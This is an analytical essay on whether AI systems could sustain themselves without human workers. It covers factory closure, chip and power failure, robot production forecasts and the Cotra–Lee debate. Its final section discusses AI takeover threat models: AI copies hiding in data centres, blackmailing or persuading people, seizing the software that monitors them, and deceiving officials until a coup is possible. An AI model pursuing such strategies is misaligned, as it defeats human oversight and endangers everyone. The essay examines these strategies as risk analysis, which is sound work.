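In the summer of 1980, a group working for NASA considered the smallest industry that could reproduce itself. They proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, where it would dig up soil, extract materials from it, make parts and gradually enlarge itself. In their report, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, they called the central problem closure, meaning whether a manufacturing system can supply itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs. Engineers also use the word for the share of its needs that a system can meet.

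To keep running without people, a factory needs closure in matter, energy and information, meaning that it can make each thing it needs, power the work and control it. It also has to make enough of each thing, quickly enough. A chip factory that could make every type of chip an AI population used would still fail to sustain that population if 100,000 chips broke each year and the factory made only 50,000.

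Closure is difficult because every new machine has parts of its own. Suppose engineers list 1,000 kinds of part in a factory and find that making each one requires *n* further kinds that aren't yet on the list. Those extra parts require more parts, and the full list comes to

1,000 × (1 + *n* + *n*² + …) = 1,000/(1 − *n*), if *n* is less than 1.

The list has 2,000 kinds of part if *n* is 0.5, 10,000 if *n* is 0.9, and 100,000 if *n* is 0.99. If *n* is 1 or more, the list never ends. Designers can lower *n* by using the same few shafts, motors and bearings in every machine.

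Closure is clearly possible in principle. *Self-replicating systems*, a 1980 NASA paper by von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, argued that the world's machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, which take a finite number of operations to make, so a finite number of machines can make them all. The human economy already makes all its own machines, with people's help. But the machines needed could still amount to most of the industry on Earth, and the NASA group said nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

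Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that particular factories could make 90 to 96 per cent, by weight, of what they needed. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", because a factory needs only a little of them but can't do without them. They included ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics. For a factory on the Moon, it made sense to send these parts from Earth, since they are light and hard to make. An AI population without people would have no human suppliers to send them. Because it runs on microelectronics, even a factory that made 96 per cent of what it needed could leave out the most important component.

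The AI systems could keep running for a while on a stockpile of parts they can't make themselves. If a machine economy can make a share *c* of its machinery by weight, each ton of stockpiled parts lets it build 1/(1 − *c*) tons of machinery.

| Share it can make itself (*c*) | Machinery per ton of stored parts |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons |
| 96% | 25 tons |
| 99% | 100 tons |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tons |
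| 100% | No limit |

A 100-ton factory with 96 per cent closure and 100 tons of vitamin parts could add 2,500 tons of machinery, or 25 factories like itself, before growth stopped. That is fewer than five doublings. Starting with ten times as many vitamin parts would allow only about three more.

This matters for the optimistic argument because closure could rise smoothly from 96 to 99 to 99.9 per cent over several years while the machines still ultimately depended on people. The dependence would end only when someone automated the last few parts. A government that tracked the percentage would see smaller and smaller increases. A better measure would be how long the machines could keep running on stored parts, since that changes most as the dependence nears its end.

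The NASA group calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get enough of each element, and the last few per cent also required the most soil. If an element makes up a share *O* of the finished machinery and a share *I* of the soil, and the factory recovers a share *E* of it, then each kilogram of machinery requires *O*/(*EI*) kilograms of soil. Aluminium makes up 6.8 per cent of the soil, so at the 93 per cent recovery the group assumed, machinery that was one tenth aluminium would need about 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so at the same recovery rate, machinery that was 1 per cent copper would need nearly 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram.

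A factory that used the 84 elements of American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery to obtain all of them. The group's own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. In every case the group examined, 2 to 14 kilograms were enough to supply more than 90 per cent of the factory's materials, so most of the soil was needed for the small share that remained.

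AI systems on Earth would have richer ores than the Moon's, along with scrapyards and factories that people had already built. These would make raw materials much easier to get, but would help less with precision parts. The group's work was a design on paper, so we can't learn from it how many gaps would turn up once somebody tried to run such a factory.

Real factories of the period had not come close to running without people. Freitas and Zachary describe a system at Ingersoll-Rand that used six computer-controlled machine tools to make about 500 different parts. It needed three operators and a supervisor on each shift, where manual methods would have needed about 30 operators. Even the plant that a Japanese study aimed for would have kept a crew of ten, in place of about 750 workers.

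### Would the chips or the power give out first?

If everyone died before AI systems could make chips, the systems would have to rebuild chip production before too many of their existing chips failed. If a fraction *f* of the working chips fails each year and rebuilding takes *T* years, the fraction still working at the end is (1 − *f*)ᵀ. The failure rates below are illustrations. Real rates depend on the chip, its temperature and its workload.

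| Chips failing each year (*f*) | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 94% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 11% | 1% |

Chips could therefore last a long time. If 10 per cent of them failed each year, it would take almost 44 years for the number of working chips to fall to a hundredth of what it was. AI systems could make them last longer by keeping most of them switched off as spares.

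Electricity would usually fail much sooner. Gas-fired power stations burn gas as the pipeline delivers it. Coal-fired stations typically keep enough coal for weeks or a few months. A nuclear reactor can run for 18 months or more without new fuel, but it needs operators and normally shuts down if it loses its connection to the grid. On a large grid, supply also has to match demand every second, and both would change abruptly if everyone died. A data centre's backup generators might run for a few days before their diesel ran out.

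Suppose the power lasted three months. If 10 per cent of chips failed each year, 97 per cent would still work when the power ran out, and if 20 per cent failed each year, 95 per cent would. Half the chips would fail within those three months only if the failure rate were about 94 per cent a year. So the power would run out first at any plausible failure rate, unless the AI systems had prepared a supply they could run themselves.

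Such a supply needn't be large. Hydroelectric dams, wind turbines and solar panels don't need fuel deliveries, and the small solar farm described above could power 1,000 chips. Cooling might fail before the chips did. Suppose 10 per cent of the chips fail each year, and each hall also has a 50 per cent chance each year of permanently losing its cooling because nobody is there to replace a pump. The expected fraction of chips still running after three years is (0.9 × 0.5)³, or about 9 per cent. If the cooling never failed, it would be 73 per cent, so a few robots that could replace pumps would help more than a warehouse of spare chips.

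The robots would need repairs as well. Lee worried about a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow grinds down, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when cut. If 10,000 robots each wore out one motor a week, they would use 520,000 motors a year, and a stockpile of a million would last less than two years. If the AI systems needed only 1,000 robots and each wore out one motor a month, the same stockpile would last more than 80 years. Lee accepted that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could keep repairing or replacing them even if they broke down every week, but he thought it would need far more than a thousand.

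The calculation assumes that failures are independent and equally likely every year. But equipment of the same age tends to wear out around the same time, and a flood or fire could destroy a whole site. An AI population that depended on one data centre and one solar farm could lose everything within hours.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The length of *T* depends heavily on what the AI systems know. Lee asked his readers to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details about particular machines, such as the settings that prevent a certain fault, and perhaps nobody has written these down. This is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job and find hard to put into words. In the NASA group's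 terms, the factories would have closure in matter and energy but not in information.

If he is right about the decades, the table above looks much worse for the AI. After 20 years, 12 per cent of the chips would be left at an annual failure rate of 10 per cent, and 1 per cent at a rate of 20 per cent.

Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI systems to do the Taiwanese workers' jobs, because automating that work would be profitable. She added that AI systems might also become so good at learning that they could restart a factory by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first and experimenting until it went well. Lee had already raised the first possibility, allowing that by then companies might have automated the routine work and some AI might hold all the information the others needed.

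Cotra's first reply is strong if people disappear late, after years of automation. It barely applies to an AI that acts before then, and it applies best to the work that companies most want to automate. Collier pointed out that many suppliers further upstream may have less incentive to train an AI on their process. An AI may learn how to run a famous chip factory more easily than how a small firm purifies one of the factory's chemicals.

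Her second reply doesn't depend on anyone having trained the AI on the job, but physical experiments take time, and thinking faster would not speed up the chemical processes. An advanced chip spends roughly three months going through a factory. If an AI needed 20 complete runs, one after another, to get the process right, that would take five years. If 10 per cent of the chips it runs on failed each year, 59 per cent would be left by then. A cleverer AI would learn more from each run and need fewer. It could also test single steps separately or try several settings at once. Those are good reasons to expect a restart to take years rather than decades, at least if the machines are undamaged and supplies are available.

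Cotra also suggested that AI might never have to master the present stack. Very intelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop small, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. Her essay imagined AI systems eventually running inside something like bacteria, which reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines would avoid most of the difficulties the NASA group found, because they would need few elements and no separate factory. Lee did not rule this out but thought it might take decades to develop. The suggestion matters mostly to people who already expect AI to discover radically new technology quickly.

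### RAND's study of human extinction

In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, studied what AI would need to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by looking at nuclear war, disease and climate change.

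RAND researchers concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Disease was a plausible threat, but a germ that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To cause extinction, the AI would also have to find and kill communities that had cut themselves off. A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but the researchers wrote, in a report quoted by The Sociable, that it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in bringing this about.

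The team identified four things an AI would need:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without human support

The last was necessary because the AI would still have to kill the survivors after society had started to collapse. The team thought an attempt would fail if any of the four was missing. They also thought somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

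RAND's fourth requirement is easier to meet than Cotra's definition. To meet it, an AI would have to keep enough machines running to find the survivors, which might take months or years, but it wouldn't have to make new chips. It would need to maintain itself after that only if it wanted to outlast humanity. Dependence on human labour therefore gives a weaker guarantee against extinction if an AI is willing to destroy itself.

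The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objected that the RAND study considered the wrong order of events. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a country they want to take over. The Observatory's example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender. An AI that gained control in a similar way could decide later whether to kill people, and could then use any method and take any length of time.

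The objection leaves RAND's finding about sudden extinction largely intact, since an AI that killed everyone at once would still have to survive the collapse that followed. But if the objection is right, it matters much less whether an AI could rebuild before its chips failed, because an AI that already ruled people could keep them working in power stations and chip factories while it built robots to replace them.

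## How quickly could the need for human workers disappear?

An AI that kept people at work in power stations and chip factories would need them only until it had enough robots. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. AI becomes self-sufficient when that number reaches zero, and step 4 of the optimistic argument assumes that the number would fall slowly enough for people to watch. If it started at 20 million and fell by two million a year, they would have ten years to watch it fall. But it could stay near 20 million for most of those years and reach zero in the last two.

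### Ten years or fifty

In a 2026 conversation with Lee, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that in the early 2030s AI would probably outdo the best human experts at everything people can do remotely from a computer. Such systems could use human workers to build robots, and perhaps a year or two later the robots might do all the work of making more AI. She also doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would hold the AI industry back for more than a couple of years once the technology worked.

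Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough, as she thinks was true of driverless cars. If she is right, the need for human workers could drop before anyone builds another robot. Thousands of robots with adequate bodies would already be in laboratories and warehouses, and a software update could make most of them useful within days.

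In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) gives some evidence for her view. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. Amputees farm and weld using a split hook with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Crude hands can evidently do skilled work if a good enough mind controls them. But Binder notes that remote control was worth the trouble only where a person couldn't be present, so these machines are better evidence that robots could do such work than that they could do it cheaply.

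Lee thinks robot bodies are a long way off too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up with just enough force not to crush it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued, in Collier's summary, that engineers don't even have the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. Others answer that a robot could combine different sensors, as driverless cars combine cameras with radar and laser sensors.

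Lee also worries about cost and repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Six years before the conversation, he had visited a university where a company called Starship used small wheeled robots to deliver lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee wasn't sure exactly why, but he suspected that engineering, maintenance and thin profit margins all played a part.

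Driverless cars fit both views. Lee says that ten years ago the software of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, but that it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99 per cent would take. That supports Cotra's belief that the mind was the difficult part. Lee adds that Waymo now has a car that works but will still take years to replace most taxis. But an AI population could manage with far fewer machines than that, since it would only have to automate the industries that keep it running.

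Lee also thinks companies will usually have little reason to buy a humanoid. A simpler robot bolted to the factory floor can do 90 per cent of a task more cheaply, and a person can carry the parts to it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job this way, hire people for the rest, and expand. If they did this everywhere, AI systems that now need 20 million people would still need between 200,000 and one million.

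### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Most working robots today are industrial arms. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. At that rate, the number would double about every eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, and robot makers shipped almost 250,000 service robots for professional uses such as moving goods. The IFR counts an average of 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide.

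Humanoid robots are much rarer, and counts of them vary widely. The IFR counted about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, excluding consumer and military models, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Fortune (2026) cited the research firm Omdia's figure of more than 13,000, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gave a higher one. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reported worldwide counts of 19,100 and more than 22,000, as well as a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone had shipped over 30,000.

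All the counts show rapid growth. Counterpoint's figure of 22,000 was nearly four times its figure for the same months of 2025, so shipments were doubling about every six months. IT之家's *Counterpoint: Global humanoid robot shipments top 16,000 in Q3* (2026) reported that companies shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter. Measured from the average quarter in the first half of the year, shipments were then doubling about every eight months. The bank Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of Chinese shipments for 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026).

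Few of these robots replace workers, though. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, said that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work. They had gone to research institutions and to companies that wanted data to improve AI models. Carmakers were testing humanoids in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" per plant. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), 13 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehousing and logistics. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that guide visitors or serve customers in places like theme parks and shops. Robots in one chain of automated pharmacies had moved from a trial to daily work, but factory and warehouse projects were still mostly proofs of concept.

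Robots have become more capable. Binder notes that some can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. In 2025, Google DeepMind showed videos of robots coping with small disturbances to their surroundings, which Cotra counted as an advance in general-purpose robotics. Humanoid robots ran a half marathon in Beijing in 2026, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) reported significant technical progress since the previous year's race.

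Lee thinks large movements such as dancing are fairly easy for robots and handling objects is hard, so he would not find the race very informative. According to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*, the Chinese company AgiLink says it has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands and that its newest model is the first with touch sensors over its whole surface. But these are a manufacturer's claims, and a robot with such a hand may still lack the skill to use its sensors.

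Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number has started to rise quickly enough to worry him. But he had in mind robots cheap and reliable enough to do most tasks, and so far people have mainly bought humanoids to study them or to entertain visitors.

### Why steady doubling can look sudden

Cotra asked Lee whether they should simply extend the trend, as forecasters do for solar panels, once robots had good enough bodies and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is very predictable once it has started, but he thought repairs could still make the forecast wrong.

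Suppose companies make 20,000 adequate robots in the first year and double their output every year. After *n* years they have made

20,000 × (2ⁿ − 1) robots.

Suppose also that the AI production stack needs ten million workers, and that each robot replaces one of them.

| Year | Robots made that year | Total so far | People still needed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 9.98 million |
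| 3 | 80,000 | 140,000 | 9.86 million |
| 5 | 320,000 | 620,000 | 9.38 million |
| 7 | 1.28 million | 2.54 million | 7.46 million |
| 8 | 2.56 million | 5.10 million | 4.90 million |
| 9 | 5.12 million | 10.22 million | 0 |

If robot output doubles every year, companies take about nine years to make ten million robots, and they make about half of them in the last year. If output doubles every six months, it takes about five years, and they make about half of the robots in the last six months.

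The growth rate never changes, so this is a smooth process. But the number of people AI needs would fall by only 6 per cent in the first five years. A forecaster who expected it to keep falling by 320,000 a year, as it had in year 5, would conclude that AI would need people for another 29 years, when it would actually need them for another four. Someone who tracked robot production on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line, could have predicted almost from the beginning when AI would stop needing people.

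Many objections to the example change the date less than one might expect, because each factor of two adds only one doubling:

- If companies start at 50,000 robots a year, about what forecasters expected for 2026, they reach the total 16 months sooner.
- If each robot does only a third of a person's work, they need 30 million robots, which takes 19 months longer.
- If each robot wears out after a year, about half of all the robots ever made are still working at any time. That adds one year.
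- If each robot lasts only a week, it adds about six years, and factories then have to replace ten million robots every week.

Lee's worry about repairs is therefore much stronger if robots break down in weeks than if they last for years, and it is strongest if the doubling stops early. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reported that demand for industrial robots took ten years to double, and that installations in 2024 were slightly below their 2022 level. If humanoid production levelled off at a million a year and each robot lasted five years, at most five million would be in use at once.

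Forecasters expect the doubling to continue until at least 2030. The Straits Times cites Bank of America figures of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, which imply a doubling about every 13 months. IDC's forecast of more than 510,000 in 2030 assumes growth of nearly 95 per cent a year, or a doubling every 12 or 13 months. If those rates continued after 2030, total production would pass ten million in about 2033 or 2034. That is within Cotra's ten years, but she would be right only if the robots could do the work.

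Even with ten million good robots, a single task that only people can do, such as repairing one kind of machine in a chip factory, can keep AI's whole supply chain dependent on humans. AI systems might then need only a few hundred people, but would eventually fail without them.

The end of dependence could be hard to date even with good records. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, many robots are working, and people still do odd jobs. Nobody would know how replaceable those last people were, because companies would have no reason to remove them all to find out.

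### When AI directs unskilled workers

AI systems could still need as many workers as before without depending on any particular person. In the arrangement described in the first section, an AI watches through a worker's camera and gives instructions through an earpiece. A worker in a chip factory wouldn't have to know what a valve did, as long as the AI could see it and tell the worker which way to turn it.

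Lee thinks this could come a decade or more before fully capable robots. His doubts are mostly about robots' bodies, and human workers already have hands that feel, heal and last for decades. According to Cotra, he had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the mental abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years. If that happened and robots took 50 years, his median forecast, the stage could last 40 years. Under Cotra's expectations, it might last only a year or two.

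Kokotajlo described the same stage to Rodriguez in September 2025. He imagined a company with superintelligent AI paying millions of people to work in special economic zones. The company could hire people who knew nothing about construction, and the AI would watch through their phones and tell them where each part went. He expected this to work better than ordinary construction because every worker would have an expert supervisor.

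The need for human expertise could disappear faster than the need for human labour, because software is easy to copy. A company needs years to build ten million robots, but if it has an AI that can direct one power station crew, it can use that AI to direct every crew in the country as soon as it has enough computers. A government that counted only the people AI needed would miss this change, so it would also have to count the people who couldn't be replaced by an untrained person following an AI's instructions.

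Coaching through an earpiece has limits. An experienced welder's skill is partly in the hands, and an AI that sees through a phone can't feel whether a bolt is about to shear. But the workers themselves might help remove those limits. Engineers already train robots on recordings of people operating machines remotely, and millions of coached workers would produce recordings of almost every physical job. If robots could learn from those recordings, the stage might be shorter than Lee expects.

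Lee thought a society of this kind would still need tens of millions of people because the work is spread over so many places. They would be easy to replace one at a time, but not all at once.

### How fast could robots build more robots?

In the robot example, output doubles on a fixed schedule. But some researchers expect growth to speed up sharply once robots can build the factories that make robots. Forethought, the Oxford research institute where Davidson works, set out this idea in *The industrial explosion* (2025).

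Forethought divides the process into three stages. In the first, people work under AI direction, which might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace those people in factories that can build copies of themselves, and each doubling might take about a year with current physical technology. In the third, machines build things at a very small scale and can double much faster.

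Kokotajlo expects the early robots to come from car factories, since robots and cars use similar parts and materials. American car factories made a similar switch in the Second World War, when they began making military aircraft. The world's car factories make about 90 million cars a year. If they switched to robots, they could make between 100 million and one billion human-sized robots a year, according to an estimate in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Even at the lower rate, they would make ten million robots in about five weeks. Conversion would therefore replace several years of doubling with one large step, although the factories would still need parts that they don't make now, such as dexterous hands and the chips that control them.

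Binder's estimate uses the most data. He used a method developed by the economist Wassily Leontief in the 1930s, which records what every industry buys from every other. He applied it to US government tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries and the machines and buildings each one uses. He then replaced human workers with robots and computer chips and calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together.

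The idea is easier to see with one industry. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials and energy and requires *k* dollars of machines and buildings, of which a share *d* wears out every year. If the owners reinvest a share *s* of what is left after paying for materials, the industry grows each year by

*s*(1 − *a*)/*k* − *d*.

If *a* is 0.45, *k* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, an industry that reinvests everything grows by 100 per cent a year. If it reinvests half, it grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles in a little under two years. These values are invented, but Binder's full calculation gives similar results. He found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested half its output, that output would double every 20 months.

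People currently consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody would be there to work in them. Robots remove that limit, and Binder expects them to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

The estimates differ mostly because they describe different stages or assume different technology.

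| Source | What it assumes | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's growth model, as 80,000 Hours describes it | A general-purpose robot for under $10,000 | About 2.6 years |
| Binder | 2017 production methods, with construction delays | Under two years |
| *The industrial explosion* | Robot factories with current physical technology | About a year |
| Kokotajlo | The physical upper limit for robots | A few weeks, possibly hours |

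Kokotajlo took his upper limit for a robot economy's growth rate from living things. Grass doubles every few weeks from sun and a little water, and algae double within hours, so he saw no physical law against a robot economy growing as fast. He didn't expect it to start at that speed, and he allowed that fast doubling may get harder as things get bigger. Doubling a robot economy would also be much harder than growing more grass, because it would involve building mines, chip factories and power lines, and waiting for concrete to set.

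Even Binder's slower rate applies only after automation. In his simulation of the transition, the whole economy takes several years to double the first time because it starts with few robots and too few machine tools to make more. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two, while robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. He thought human employment in factories might rise during the boom because companies would be desperate to build. Industry could therefore look more dependent on people than ever shortly before it stopped needing them.

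Economists who doubt that change will be sudden often cite the past 150 years. As Cotra summarised their view, electricity, television and computers all arrived without lifting growth in the richest countries much above 2 per cent a year. These economists argue that predictions of sudden change have usually left out some bottleneck. Their opponents look further back, to when growth was perhaps 0.1 per cent a year, and conclude that 2 per cent is not a natural limit. They also point out that no earlier machine could replace workers in general.

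Binder answered several objections. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so costlier minerals would barely slow growth, though cheap oil would run out. If robots could do 19 of every 20 tasks, people who had lost other work could do the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. He thought someone would probably have automated that task by then. Regulation would slow the boom, but he expected some country to allow it for the profits.

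These answers support rapid growth better than they support independence. An economy that grew 20-fold while people still did a twentieth of the tasks would employ as many people as before, and it would stop if those people stopped working. Binder's calculation also assumes that Cotra is right in the dispute with Lee, because it starts with AI that can do any job a person can and robots that can carry out its instructions. He says current AI systems are not close to this. If Lee is right about hands and repairs, the yearly doubling could be decades away even if the estimate is correct.

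### Microscopic and biological machines

The fastest imaginable route would rely on the tiny, partly biological self-copying machines that Cotra suggested, and would hardly use ordinary robots. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, describes three industrial phases, the last of which is atomically precise manufacturing (building things with control over the position of each atom). Davidson and MacAskill also discussed the case for physical industry that doubles every week.

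At that speed, the change would be abrupt even for people who were measuring it. Something that doubles weekly grows from 1 per cent of its final size to full size in under seven weeks. There might also be no robot sales, new mines or converted car factories beforehand, because most of the preparation would be research in a few laboratories.

There is very little evidence for this route. Living things show that matter can copy itself within days, but no organism makes computer chips or repairs power stations, and nobody has built a machine that copies itself this way and does useful industrial work. Forecasters can extrapolate from trends in robot production or battery prices, but this route has no trend to extrapolate from, so they have to judge how quickly a much more intelligent AI could invent something that people don't know how to make. Cotra said that she and Lee disagree about that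 as well.

Kokotajlo compared robots to aeroplanes, which are useful even though they can't repair themselves as birds do. Lee also used the comparison, but thought some jobs might need machines with abilities more like a bird's. Nobody knows how to build a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird, and robots that heal like a human hand might likewise need a technology that takes decades to develop. Cotra still found it hard to give this route a very low probability, so even a complete halt in robot production would not make her confident that AI would go on needing people.

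## Could AI take control while it still needed human workers?

AI might need people for decades and still take control of the world long before that need ended. According to step 3 of the optimistic argument, a takeover would have to wait until AI either no longer needed human labour or already carried out a large share of production. The condition about labour is right if takeover means killing everyone, because an AI that did so while people were still repairing its power stations would soon shut down. But it might instead rule people and keep them working on the repairs, as human rulers have long done with the people who grew their food.

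Cotra accepts both points. She adds that AI might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it lacked, perhaps in secret. She thinks developers certainly shouldn't wait for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before putting safety measures in place.

### How control could come first

In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than humans could defeat humanity if they worked together. He counts killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone as defeat, so his definition includes AI systems that take control and keep humans as workers.

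He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The same amount of computing as the training took would run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The AI's owner could therefore use the training computers to run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers to run more copies.

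Karnofsky agreed that people's ability to switch the computers off would make things harder for the AI, but he expected a large population of AI systems to find somewhere safe from shutdown. The site might belong to people they had persuaded, paid or blackmailed, or the AI systems might use a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. Once the AI systems had enough allies and weapons, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

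Hiding data centres answers the worry about permission better than the worry about labour. A hidden data centre is safe from an owner who wants to switch it off, but it still gets its spare parts from the ordinary economy. Karnofsky expected the AI systems to build factories and robots later. Until then, they would depend on suppliers who didn't know they were supplying AI systems, and they could lose those suppliers in an open war.

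In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, AI risk researcher Carl Shulman suggested that in a takeover, people might lose control early and without noticing. People monitor and correct AI systems with software, so if the systems gained control of that software, everything would still appear to be going well. Companies would go on building data centres and robots for AI systems that no longer served them. He noted that people could still physically destroy the servers until the AI had either a base that could survive without humans or control of human society. On this account, an AI that controls society doesn't yet have to be self-sufficient.

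The simplest plan for such an AI would be to wait while people built it an automated army. But while it waited, its developers might replace it with a newer system or discover what it was doing. If it acted early, it would have few machines of its own and would need people to act for it. Shulman suggested that it could hire them, threaten their leaders, or offer better technology to countries that were behind in AI in return for workers and infrastructure. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to agree. Shulman answered that each government might fear that another would accept if it refused. He found it plausible that human factions, each pursuing its own interests, would do much of the work of subjugating humanity.

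AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025, gives dates to a similar sequence. An AI called Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior American officials. By December 2027 it could plausibly stage a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it doesn't try. It gives excellent advice, trades favours and mostly follows the rules. The scenario describes that month as probably the last in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. The robots come later, and in the summary of AI 2027 the AI kills everyone only once it has enough robots.

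A scenario is not evidence that any of this will happen, and Kokotajlo's median forecast for human-level AI had moved to 2029 by September 2025, when Rodriguez interviewed him. But the story is coherent, and *AI 2027* says it would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The officials already want to believe that Agent-5 is safe, because they fear losing a race with China.

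That December, Agent-5 still needs human workers for almost everything physical. Their labour gives people no protection because nobody sees a reason to withhold it. But Agent-5's position depends on trust. If the officials saw proof that it was deceiving them, they could still act, at least for a while.

### Three conquests with local help

History provides some evidence on whether a small group can gain control of people it needs. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) describes three campaigns of the early 1500s.

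| Commander | European soldiers | Opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, in Mexico | About 500 on landing in 1519, about 1,000 in the final assault | The Aztec empire, with several million people | He took the capital in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro, in Peru | 168 in 1532 | The Inca empire, which was much bigger | He seized the emperor at their first meeting |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, around the Indian Ocean | Usually about 1,000 | Richer and more populous states, some with more cannon | He held the ports he wanted by 1513 |

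Cortés landed with one soldier for every 10,000 people in the Aztec empire, if its population was five million. Kokotajlo thought the Europeans won because they had somewhat better technology and more experience of this kind of war and diplomacy. He concluded that an AI might not need overwhelming superiority to take control either. He also warned that he was not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail.

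Readers objected that Kokotajlo had left out disease. An epidemic had reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did, and the empire was also in a civil war. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled, that it struck Cortés's allies too, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He conceded that disease might have helped the Spanish dominate their allies later.

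Disease does seem to weaken the Peruvian case, because an empire that has lost its ruler and most of its people may be unable to organise a defence at all. Even if disease had destroyed nine tenths of the empire's strength, the Spanish would still have been vastly outnumbered, but that comparison is misleading if the empire could not organise the forces it had left.

Local allies explain more of Cortés's success. By Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors joined his 1,000 Spaniards in the final assault, so about 99 per cent of the army was local. Kokotajlo's later *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey, beats one rival at a time and recruits new allies after each victory.

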